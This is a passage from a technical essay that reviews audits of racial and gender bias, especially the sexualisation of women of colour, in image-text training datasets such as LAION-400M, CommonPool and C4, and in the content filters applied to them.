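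They then labelled each sufficiently large figure separately. In the hospital photograph, the nurse and the patient would each get a label, whatever the caption said about them. The caption still applies to the whole image, so counting the words that appear with each labelled person would pair "Latina" with the patient as well as the nurse.

### Who, what and how

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *SoUnD Framework*, organise dataset analysis around three questions. "Who is in the data?" covers the presence of people and signs of their identity, such as pronouns, identity words, dialect and skin tone. "What is in the data?" covers its topics, its sexual and violent images, and where it came from. "How are the two associated?" combines the first two, for example to find what share of the pictures captioned with an identity word are sexual. The researchers note whether each analysis uses the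 data directly or relies on a classifier's guess, because classifiers have their own biases.

Their list includes sexual imagery by identity word and sexual imagery by perceived identity. They rate both as low-effort analyses and cite the 2021 audit's findings about women of colour as a reason to study such associations. In their own demonstration on LAION-400M, however, they used words for sexual orientation and gender identity.

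A topic classifier sorted the captions, and the three topics most strongly associated with "lesbian" were all pornographic. "Gay" and "bisexual" each had one pornographic topic in their top three, while "transgender" and "queer" had none. Díaz and colleagues also ran an image classifier, and they warn that filtering out sexual content might remove nearly half of the entries for some identity words.

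All three top topics for the comparison term, "heterosexuality", were also pornographic. (The paper's text names "LGBT Porn" as the most frequent, but the published table does not list it.) Few people would caption an ordinary wedding photograph "heterosexual couple", so the word appears mostly where sexuality is the subject. Someone who compared "lesbian" only with "heterosexual" might therefore conclude that there was no disparity, even though ordinary pictures of lesbians are far more likely to be labelled with their sexuality than those of straight women. "White woman" may have the same problem as a comparison term.

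Some indirect evidence suggests that caption writers often leave whiteness unstated. Girrbach and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which CLIP tended to match white, male and middle-aged people to "a photo of a person", and other people to captions that named their race, gender or age. CLIP learned this pattern from captions.

In the published version of their paper, Díaz and colleagues also examined gender words in C4. The top topics for "woman" were books, history and entertainment, and those for "girl" were online media, journals and entertainment. Pornography is not among these topics, which is unsurprising because C4's builders had already excluded pages using a blocklist. The researchers do not describe their classifiers or report error rates, because they meant the examples to illustrate the scheme, not to establish new findings.

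### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues worked from a copy of LAION-400M that they had downloaded in September 2022. It contained 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7% of the original. They labelled it in five steps:

1. **Finding people.** YOLO11, an object-detection program, drew a box around each person. It drew about 277 million boxes. (An appendix gives 267 million, perhaps because two digits changed places.)
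2. **Dropping small figures.** The researchers removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. **Labelling gender.** Three models that can answer questions about images (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA) labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used them to train a classifier.
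4. **Labelling race.** They searched captions for country names and ethnic terms, took a million boxes for each of seven racial categories, and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They trained a second classifier on 25,000 boxes per category and a further 25,000 that all three models had called unclear.
5. **Labelling everyone.** The two classifiers then labelled all 200 million boxes, and a larger version of InternVL3 wrote a description of each person.

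The agreement rule in step 4 affected groups very differently, because the models agreed with the caption for 33.5% of the "Black" boxes but only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. Part of the gap comes from the Latino search terms, which included Jamaica and Haiti, so a picture of a Black Jamaican woman would drop out if any model labelled her Black. The low rate also means that the classifier learned the "Latino" category from the small minority of pictures that three models all labelled Latino. Its labels are probably more accurate for women who match a stereotype than for Latina women in general.

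Some of the training pictures may also have been pornographic, because the search terms included "Latina" and "Desi", the words that Birhane and colleagues had found beside so many explicit terms. If the women in the Latino set wore less than those in the white set, the classifier could have learned to treat bare skin as a sign of being Latina, and it would then overcount Latina women in explicit images. I know of no evidence that this happened, but anyone using the labels to study explicit content should check.

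### How far people agree with the labels

The detector was fairly accurate. One person checked 200 images and found that it was correct on 82.5%, drew a box around something that was not human in 10%, and missed somebody in 7.5%. On two datasets with human labels, detection rates differed little between demographic groups, and the small differences were in opposite directions.

The gender classifier matched its test labels 97% of the time, and the race classifier 87%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test pictures had passed the same agreement rule as the training pictures. The researchers therefore asked two people to label 648 pictures chosen to cover all the predicted groups.

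Neither human labeller chose female where the classifier had chosen male, or the reverse. Race was harder to label. The average kappa was 0.638 between a human and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. The humans often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

The classifier thus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is close to the best result one could expect when the label is a matter of perception. This agreement does not show that the labels match anyone's actual identity, and a bias shared by people and the classifier would not lower the kappa. The sample of 648 pictures was also small. Spread evenly over seven races and two genders, it would give about 46 pictures per group, too few to measure the error rate for Latina women precisely. The researchers do not report a separate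 check on explicit pictures.

### Relative change and pointwise mutual information

With labels for people, an auditor can ask whether a group appears more often than expected beside a word or topic. Girrbach and colleagues use two measures. For a group *i* and a topic *t*, relative change compares the group's share of the pictures about *t* with its share of all labelled pictures:

$$\Delta(i,t)=\frac{P(i\mid t)-P(i)}{P(i)}$$

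A value of 1 means that the group's share has doubled, and −0.5 means that it has halved. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses the same comparison as a logarithm:

$$\text{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}=\log\bigl(1+\Delta(i,t)\bigr)$$

Here *P*(*i*,*t*) is the share of all pictures that both show the group and concern the topic. If group and topic were unrelated, *P*(*i*,*t*) would equal *P*(*i*) times *P*(*t*), and the PMI would be zero. In the following invented example, the topic is explicit content and each picture shows one woman.

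| | Pictures | Explicit | Explicit rate | Relative change | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of group X | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | +60% | 0.47 |
| White women | 60,000 | 2,700 | 4.5% | −10% | −0.11 |
| Other women | 30,000 | 1,500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| All women | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | | |

Women of group X appear in 10% of all the pictures and 16% of the explicit ones, a relative change of 60%. Equivalently, 8% of the pictures they appear in are explicit, which is 1.6 times the 5% rate for all pictures.

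Both measures compare a group with everyone, not with white women. The relative rate of two groups is the ratio of their values of 1 + Δ. Here it is 1.6 / 0.9, or about 1.8, which matches 8% divided by 4.5%.

### Who is in LAION-400M, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share that show Black people, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appear in only a small fraction of the boxes. The classifier labelled race as unclear in more than half of them.

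The classifier labelled white people "unclear" more often than it did others in the test set, so their true share of the dataset is probably higher than their labelled share. This could distort a comparison of how often each group's pictures are explicit if the unclear pictures differ from the rest. For instance, a close-up of a torso might be more likely both to be explicit and to lack a racial label.

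India and countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are underrepresented in captions relative to their populations. Captions that mention India accompany about 602,000 pictures of people, and those that mention the United States accompany about 603,000, although the United States has less than a quarter of India's population. These shortfalls are consistent with Baack's argument that Common Crawl tends to miss digitally marginalised communities, but the counts do not separate ordinary pictures from explicit ones.

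The researchers then looked for 63 crime-related words in the captions, such as "thief" and "fugitive". Compared with their overall shares, groups were over- or underrepresented beside these words as follows:

| Perceived group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
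| East Asian | −22% |

Dividing the values of 1 + Δ suggests that crime words accompany Black people about 1.9 times as often as white people, and Middle Eastern people about 3.9 times as often. The word counts for "Latina" and "Desi" don't include this kind of comparison. Like other word lists, this one is imprecise, since "battery" is one of its 63 words and someone pictured beside the word "arrest" may be a police officer or a victim. The researchers report gender and race separately, so the excess for Black people could come entirely from pictures of men.

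Girrbach and colleagues' other caption tests show why a general measure of negative language is a poor substitute for a measure of sexualisation. Of the captions that were not neutral, 21% were negative for pictures of women and 33% for pictures of men. Yet *pysentimiento*, the hate-speech classifier that Birhane and colleagues had used, gave higher hatefulness scores to the captions of women's pictures. Girrbach and colleagues found that a large portion of the high scores were for explicit content, but they did not break the scores down by race.

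### Topics for women of each group

The analysis that combines race and gender uses the machine-written descriptions instead of the original captions. The researchers turned each of the roughly 200 million descriptions into an embedding and trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings. These networks learn to rebuild each embedding from a small number of "features", which tend to correspond to recurring themes. One feature might be active for descriptions of brides and another for descriptions of cricket players.

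They matched each feature *F<sub>j</sub>* to the closest labels in a list of 2,392 topics and counted how often it was active for each of 14 groups (seven races and two genders). The joint probability of a group and a topic is then a sum over all features:

$$P(i,t)=\sum_j P(i\mid F_j)\,P(t\mid F_j)\,P(F_j)$$

A group of women gets a high PMI for weddings if they make up a large share of the descriptions that activate the wedding feature and "weddings" closely matches that feature. The researchers averaged the results over 24 autoencoders and published the top 20 topics for each group. The table gives the first three for women and those closest to sex, reproduction or appearance.

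| Women perceived as | First three topics | Closest to sex, reproduction or appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Black | curriculum, curling, volcanic eruption | skin conditions, health and beauty products |
| East Asian | anime and manga, Chinese medicine, Mitsubishi | none |
| Latina | enduro (motorcycle racing), Lamborghini, cultural policy | reproductive health, women's health, eating disorders |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, freedom of religion, religious discrimination | none |
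| South Asian | Hinduism, kabaddi (a sport), Sikhism | none |
| Southeast Asian | cultural policy, culture, Java (programming language) | none |
| White | beauty pageants, contraception, birth control | those three, plus pregnancy and reproductive health |

None of the 140 entries for women is pornographic or otherwise sexualised. The nearest are "beauty pageants" and "contraception", both listed for white women. The men's lists contain no pornography either, although "male impotence" is the first entry for white men.

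There are good reasons not to take this at face value as evidence against the claim that LAION-400M sexualises women of colour more than white women.

A feature for pornographic descriptions would have had a suitable label to match in the list of topics, so the list is not the obstacle. The researchers built the list from Google's content categories and IPTC's *Media Topics*, a vocabulary of over 1,200 terms for sorting news. The IPTC entry *pornography* (2009) covers depictions of explicit acts in photographs and video.

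The descriptions are a more likely obstacle. InternVL3 was instructed to write in "plain, objective and scientific language" and to avoid subjective descriptions. It had also received safety training, which Girrbach and colleagues credit with reducing inappropriate content in its output. Such a model may describe a pornographic still as a woman with long hair lying on a bed.

Examples in *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) show that a captioning model can leave nudity out of its description. The researchers gave the captioning model LLaVA two image networks, ordinary CLIP and a version trained to suppress explicit content. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA wrote that a woman on a bed was naked. With the safer version, it described her as smiling and relaxed and did not mention that she was naked. These are selected examples from a different captioning model, so they don't establish what InternVL3 does. Girrbach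 and colleagues checked their descriptions for crime words and sentiment but report no check on nudity.

The men's lists give another reason to suspect the descriptions. Earlier audits found that the pornography in such datasets mostly shows women. If a topic appeared only in women's pictures and equally often for every race, each group of women would have a PMI of about 0.8 for it, because women make up about 45% of the people with a gender label. Many topics in the published lists have lower scores. The published scores are not strictly comparable with this figure, because the researchers sum them over several ways of grouping the topics, but one would still expect pornography to appear in at least one of the women's lists. Its absence from all of them suggests that the method failed to detect it.

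Some labels also look wrong. The top 20 for Black women include "curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", which the researchers summarise as sports and gymnastics. Descriptions of how people look seem much more likely to mention curled hair, hoop earrings and finger rings than these sports. The researchers discarded "Java" as a confusion with the Indonesian island and could not explain "volcanic eruption". An innocent label could hide a sexualised theme in the same way. For example, "Lamborghini" might reflect pictures of Latina women posing on cars, although it is also the second topic for Latino men.

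A more direct test would use explicit-content flags instead of the descriptions. LAION-400M has a flag for every image, and Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived race and gender of every person who appears large enough in an image. Combining the two would show what share of images is flagged for each of the 14 groups, including white women. Díaz and colleagues list this analysis as low-effort, but neither team published it. The flag is too unreliable for this analysis, so an auditor would need a better detector and a hand-labelled sample from each group.

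### Does the bias carry over to models?

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether associations in the data predict associations in models. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. For each word, they selected the matching pictures that showed only women or only men, and defined the dataset's gender bias as the share showing women.

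For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, they measured whether the word lay closer to pictures of women (*F*) or men (*M*):

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

*d* is the word's average cosine similarity to the women's pictures minus its average similarity to the men's, divided by σ, the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures. If the averages were 0.24 for women and 0.21 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, *d* would be 1.5, a strong female association. The researchers used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted how many showed women.

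The two biases were closely related. A linear fit explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias across words, depending on which images represented women and men. For Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% to 64%. The researchers summarise this as 60 to 70%. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, so the result for that model assumes that the two datasets associate words with gender in similar ways.

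The 60 to 70% figure measures how well a straight line predicts the model's bias from the bias in its data, not how much of the model's bias the data cause. If a model doubled every bias in its data, the figure would be 100%, even though half the model's bias came from the doubling. The researchers also did not change the data and retrain a model, which would be the best test of cause. A causal link is still very plausible, because a CLIP model's associations can come only from its training pairs and the way it learns from them.

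*Data Matters Most* supports this with a different comparison, between OpenAI's CLIP and an open version trained on LAION data with the same training objective. A larger image network reduced gender bias in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and racial bias in the open ones. If model size alone were responsible, bias should have changed in the same direction in both families.

For race, Girrbach and colleagues call their transfer results inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who were not white. The test also provides little evidence about sexualisation, since the words are mostly occupations and social roles. On two narrower lists, of crime words and personality traits, the correlation between data and model was positive but low. The results therefore do not show that LAION-400M can predict 60 to 70% of any racial disparity in sexualised output.

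### Should anyone label race from appearance?

Girrbach and colleagues give several objections to their own method. Race is a social category with no basis in genetic variation, and its boundaries change with place and time. Their seven labels mix skin colour ("Black"), geography ("East Asian") and ethnicity ("Latino"). The statistics leave out anyone who fits none of these labels, as well as people who are neither men nor women. Other researchers may treat the labels as facts, and a government or company could use the same classifiers for surveillance. Díaz and colleagues add that the signs of identity depend on context. Spanish surnames, for example, are common in both Latin America and the Philippines.

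The researchers respond that models already associate stereotypes with people's appearance, and that the source of those stereotypes can't be studied without labels. They describe the labels as records of visual cues that people connect with a race. They use the labels only for statistics about groups, and forbid their use in policing, surveillance and commercial profiling. The boxes and descriptions are public, but the race and gender labels and the classifiers are available only on request.

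Labels based on appearance are also useful for studying explicit content. A study that relies on captions cannot separate how often pornography shows Latina women from how often pornographers write "Latina". Appearance labels make this possible, at least roughly, because they apply to women whose race no caption mentions. Without them, it would be very hard to find out whether the high rate for "Latina" reflects the pictures or only the words.

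The objections are also strongest for this material. Díaz and colleagues point out that much of the pornography on the web was published without the consent of the people in it. Labelling those people by race adds another judgement they did not agree to, and makes their pictures easier to sort by race if the data leak.

Auditors could estimate explicit rates from a few thousand randomly chosen pictures per group, instead of labelling all 200 million people, and could delete the individual labels after counting them. Finding those pictures for a small group would still take a classifier or a very large random sample. The case for labelling everyone is stronger for the transfer test, which needs enough pictures for each of thousands of words.

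## What dataset filters remove and let through

Developers seldom train on everything a crawler collects. They filter it first, and every filter discards some ordinary pictures and pages along with the explicit ones. The balance between these losses determines what happens to the link between a group's name and explicit content. If a filter passes a fraction *e* of the explicit entries that name a group and a fraction *o* of the ordinary ones, then

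$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{e}{o}$$

where the odds are the number of explicit entries divided by the number of ordinary ones. Suppose that 10% of the entries for a word are explicit, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A filter that passes 20% of the explicit entries and 60% of the ordinary ones cuts the odds to 1 to 27, or an explicit share of 3.6%.

A filter widens the gap between two groups if the pass rate for explicit entries, divided by the pass rate for ordinary entries, is larger for the group that already has more explicit entries. To test for this, an auditor needs both pass rates for women of colour and for white women. No audit described here measured all four rates, but several measured some of them.

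### How a CLIP filter can prefer the worse caption

In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins in an orange spacesuit. The caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. In a second example, a plain description of Barack Obama's official portrait fell below the cut-off, while a caption repeating the conspiracy theory about his birthplace passed.

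The astronaut comparison isn't quite fair, because the housewife caption also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture. Those details, and not the word "housewife", may have raised the caption's CLIP score. Two captions that differed only in the words "astronaut" and "housewife" would have been a cleaner test. Birhane and colleagues call their examples corner cases and argue that people should worry about how easily they found them. They don't estimate how often a degrading caption scores higher than an accurate one, and neither example involves a woman of colour.

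The examples show that the filter measures association, and that a caption can score higher for matching a stereotype. A pornographic title containing "Latina" could score higher in the same way if CLIP learned the word from similar titles. Finding out whether this happens often enough to change a dataset would require a larger study.

### Pass rates in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues audited CLIP filtering on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. Like the DataComp researchers, they scored every pair with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. CommonPool's builders had already removed entries flagged by their explicit-content detectors, so the audit shows the effect of CLIP filtering on the remaining pairs.

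The researchers searched the captions for identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, compared with 48% for English captions in general. Captions with words for sexual minorities, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", passed much less often than captions with the other identity words.

They then looked at captions that contained two identity words. Captions with "Latina", "Latino" or "Latinx" passed the filter more often when the other word referred to women than when it referred to men, and so did captions with "Asian". Captions with "European" showed the opposite pattern. Hong and colleagues connect this to the long history of sexualising Latina and Asian women in American media, and suggest that the filtered dataset may overrepresent captions about these women.

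This result may rest on very small samples, because the researchers reported any combination with at least 10 entries. If 6 of 10 captions pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The result for "Asian" is better supported than the one for "Latina", because "asian" also stood out in a separate comparison limited to words that appeared in at least 100 captions. It was among the words whose pass rate rose most beside words for women, along with "queen" and "girl". "Career" and "technology" were among those that had higher pass rates beside words for men.

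A high pass rate may also reflect ordinary pictures rather than sexualised ones. Stock photography had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website in the audit, and "Asian woman working on laptop" is a typical stock caption. If such pictures explain the result, the filter is keeping ordinary images that would lower the explicit share. Checking this would require sorting the surviving captions into explicit and ordinary ones.

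The word search also leaves out important groups. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" because captions mostly used them to describe clothes, so the analysis has no figure for Black women or white women as such. The comparison also excludes captions that contain "Latina" but no separate word for a woman.

The results for faces were different. The researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon's Rekognition software, which found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Images of men passed 3.8 percentage points more often than images of women. There were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The researchers sorted the faces by race by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database who had stated their own race and gender. From lowest to highest, the pass rates were for faces with embeddings near those of Asian, white,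 Latino and Black people. The order was the same among women, and the pass rate for Black women was 29%.

The filter therefore seems more likely to keep pictures whose captions mention Asian women, but less likely to keep pictures that show their faces. This is possible because many pictures of Asian women have captions that don't mention them, or captions in languages that CLIP handles poorly. The method for identifying race from photographs is particularly weak for Latina women, putting only 65% of them in the right racial group in tests, compared with 91% of people overall.

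Geography may matter more than either measure. Images from websites in non-Western countries passed the CLIP filter less often than images from Western ones, and the same was true of news sites. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers looked only at English captions. The filter is more likely to discard a newspaper photograph of a Nigerian minister or an Indian engineer than a similar photograph from an American newspaper, although a dataset needs such ordinary images to balance the explicit ones.

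Hong and colleagues avoid claiming that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text, which would raise their pass rate under any filter that checks captions.

### Explicit text that survived two filters

CommonPool's detectors missed some explicit text. To estimate how much, Hong and colleagues looked up 100,000 of the dataset's websites, which supplied about 400,000 entries, in Cloudflare's website classification service. They then read the captions from every site that the service placed in categories covering pornography, nudity, violence and extremism.

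| | Before the CLIP filter | After the CLIP filter | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries from such sites | 4,104 | 1,038 | 25% |
| Entries with explicit text | 211 | 11 | 5% |

Five of the explicit captions contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to open those images.

The CLIP filter passed 5% of these captions, with a margin of error from about 3% to 9%, compared with 30% of all entries. This is evidence against the idea that explicit captions generally pass a CLIP filter. But the 211 captions are an unusual sample, because CommonPool's text filter had already removed the entries it recognised as explicit. Some of the published examples are fragments that look like link text or thumbnail labels, which may describe their pictures badly. LAION used no comparable text filter before CLIP, so a clear pornographic title may have been more likely to pass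 there.

Hong and colleagues extrapolate from these counts to all 12.8 billion entries in CommonPool. They estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million entries have explicit text, and that 250,000 to 450,000 of these would pass the CLIP filter. They also estimate that about 130 million entries come from the flagged websites, of which 32 to 34 million would pass.

These ranges, which the paper calls 95% confidence intervals, are too narrow. The two ranges for explicit text match one standard error on either side of the estimate, which gives roughly 68% confidence. With only 11 surviving captions, a 95% interval runs from about 180,000 to 630,000. It should be wider still, because the researchers sampled websites and one site can contribute many similar captions.

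The true totals are probably higher than all these figures, because the researchers counted only English text from websites that Cloudflare had flagged and did not look at images. The audit is good evidence that explicit material survives both filters. However, the researchers did not record whom the captions describe, so the audit has no pass rate for explicit captions about Latina, Black, Asian or white women.

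### What C4's blocklist removed

The removal of harmless text is easier to see in text filters. To clean C4, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene terms. The list was compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting such words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions.

The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of these pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

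A program trained on 60 million geolocated tweets then estimated which variety of English each page was written in. The blocklist removed the following shares:

- **African American English:** 42%
- **Hispanic-aligned English:** 32%
- **White-aligned English:** 6.2%
- **Other:** 7.2%

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the pages and Hispanic-aligned English 0.09%. The differences in removal rates are very large partly because the list includes words that are insults when outsiders use them but much milder among the people they refer to. Some of the difference may also come from the program, which learned from tweets and might class any informal or sexual page as African American English, whoever wrote it. The rates concern how people write, not whom they write about, so a Black woman's blog about her work and a pornographic page written in slang could both count.

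Dodge and colleagues used pointwise mutual information to rank identity words by how strongly they were associated with deletion by the blocklist. Words for sexual orientation ranked highest. They read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Among the racial and ethnic words, "Latina" and "Latino", which the researchers counted together, had the strongest association with deletion. "European" and "white" had the weakest associations of all the words. This is the closest a text audit has come to comparing how often obscene words accompany different racial terms, and it agrees with the high rate for "Latina" in LAION-400M. The evidence is still rough because the count includes men, the blocklist contains slurs as well as sexual words, and "white" often describes paint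 or wine. "Caucasian", which almost always refers to people, ranked right next to "Asian", so an auditor could report a gap for Asian people by comparing "Asian" with "white", but almost none by comparing it with "Caucasian".

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, avoided this problem by counting named people instead of racial words. They sampled Common Crawl's August 2024 release, found the names of people listed in the database Wikidata, and classified them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from outside the West and members of minorities such as African Americans. They then applied several filters and measured how much text mentioning each group the filters removed.

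| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase (a list of hateful terms) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |

Filtering with C4's list removed more text about both groups of women than about either group of men, and it removed the most about Western women. Filtering with the list of hateful terms removed the most text about post-colonial women. This is likely because C4's list is full of sexual words, which appear in gossip about Western celebrities, while the other list is full of slurs.

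This doesn't contradict the finding about "Latina". People with a Wikidata entry are mostly public figures, whom writers mention by name, while pornography sites use "Latina" as a label for women who may be unknown. Stranisci and Hardmeier also deleted single sentences, whereas C4's builders deleted whole pages. Post-colonial women accounted for only 4% of all mentions before any filtering, so there was very little text about them to remove.

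Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists. Their case is strong for a list this crude, but going by their own figures, dropping it without a replacement would have put roughly nine million largely sexual pages back into C4. The list also affected Google's T5 model, whose vocabulary came from the filtered text. T5 has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into two tokens.

### Fewer women in DALL·E 2's training data

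In 2022, OpenAI described how it filtered the training images for its image generator DALL·E 2. The company trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch as many as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. It reasoned that developers can train a model on more material later but can hardly remove what it has already learned. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures were false alarms.

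OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

Captions showed the same shift, with filtering reducing the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so "woman" became about 9% less frequent relative to "man". OpenAI suggests that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, that the classifiers may be more likely to flag women, or both. Leu and colleagues later found false alarms for women in other detectors, which makes the second explanation plausible.

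The company's remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. To avoid listing every affected category by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set each picture's weight to

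$$w(\text{image})=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. After reweighting, the changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down. The post swaps the order of the two words here, so it is unclear which went up. The reweighted model also behaved more like the unfiltered one on prompts that had shown the bias.

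Reweighting restored the number of women but might not restore the variety of what they are doing. The highest weights go to pictures that resemble the deleted ones, and among pictures of women those could be the most revealing ones that got through. OpenAI kept the second classifier simple so that it would respond to broad categories such as "woman" and not to the filter's exact rule, which should limit the problem. OpenAI did not publish figures by race. A simple classifier might also fail to distinguish a group as small as South Asian women, and their pictures would then get the average weight for all women even if the filter had removed a far larger share of them.

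For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI said it wanted to keep more data and reduce the bias against generating women. An early version of the model sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts, and OpenAI dealt with these mainly by checking the model's output. OpenAI does not say whether the looser filters caused them.

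### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel published findings showing that LAION's policy of tagging explicit images instead of removing them had failed. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset. LAION took its datasets down the same day and told Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". It later complained that it had learned of the investigation from a journalist only a day before publication.

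Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped LAION clean the dataset by supplying lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, so LAION could find known abuse images without opening them. Of more than 16 million hashes, 2,236 matched links in LAION-5B. Thiel had found 1,008 that still worked, and many of the rest were probably dead.

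LAION's own explicit-content detector gave the vast majority of the matches scores above 0.99, but LAION only tagged them instead of removing them. Removing everything with a very high score would have deleted most of the known abuse images without anyone having to identify them as abuse.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, has two versions:

- **Research** leaves out images that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their text. This removed 65 million entries, or 1.1%.
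- **Research-safe** leaves out everything above 0.45, a cut-off that LAION chose after looking at examples. This removed 176 million entries, or 3.0%.

Neither figure is broken down by the people shown or named. Comparing the two versions would make that fairly easy, because the research version contains about 111 million entries that the research-safe version lacks. Counting the captions that contain "Latina woman", "Black woman" and "white woman" in each version would show what share of each term's entries passed the stricter rule. Nobody would need to open an image, although LAION releases the caption tables only to researchers who apply and identify themselves. Reading a few hundred of the deleted captions for each term would then show how many were explicit.

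### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent image generators are trained on much more heavily filtered data than Stable Diffusion 1.5 was. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering for a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, including a filter for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images. Two models similar to CLIP then remove mismatched captions. The pipeline for *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) uses a ready-made explicit-content classifier and also discards unattractive images. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses only images with an explicit-content score of 0.1 or less at every stage of training, while its rules on size and watermarks start loose and become stricter.

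Scores from different detectors are not comparable, so a cut-off of 0.1 is not necessarily strict. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) provides better evidence. It applied a cut-off of 0.2 to LAION's own scores in LAION-Pop, a selection of highly rated images, and kept over 90% of the pictures. The share removed could be as much as a tenth, three times the share that LAION removed from LAION-5B with a cut-off of 0.45. Some of the difference may come from LAION-Pop's different mix of pictures, but a cut-off this low probably also removes many ordinary pictures, especially of women.

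*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete public account of filtering, for an open dataset. It reduced 2.9 billion entries from LAION and other collections to 103.8 million, mostly by first dropping small and unattractive images. It kept LAION entries only if they were also in the research-safe version of Re-LAION, which removed 1.29 million. It then ran three explicit-content detectors and deleted every image that any of them flagged, removing another 1.19 million. Together, these two steps removed 2.1% of the images that remained before them.

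Deleting a picture when any of three detectors flags it reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged a different 2% of ordinary pictures of women, the three would delete 6%. As a final check, Aubin and colleagues looked at the 100 images in the dataset most similar to each of a few explicit pictures and found nothing harmful. That is encouraging, but this check would miss explicit images that look unlike the examples, and it can't show whether the filter removed ordinary pictures of some women.

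Two of MONET's other rules may matter as much to women of colour. The team excluded well-known stock-photo websites, mainly because of their restrictive licences, but these sites supply many everyday pictures with captions such as "Black woman at a meeting". The team also used an automatic score for visual appeal, which reflects somebody's taste. Neither rule concerns explicit content, but each could change the share of a group's pictures that are explicit by removing more ordinary pictures of one group than of another.

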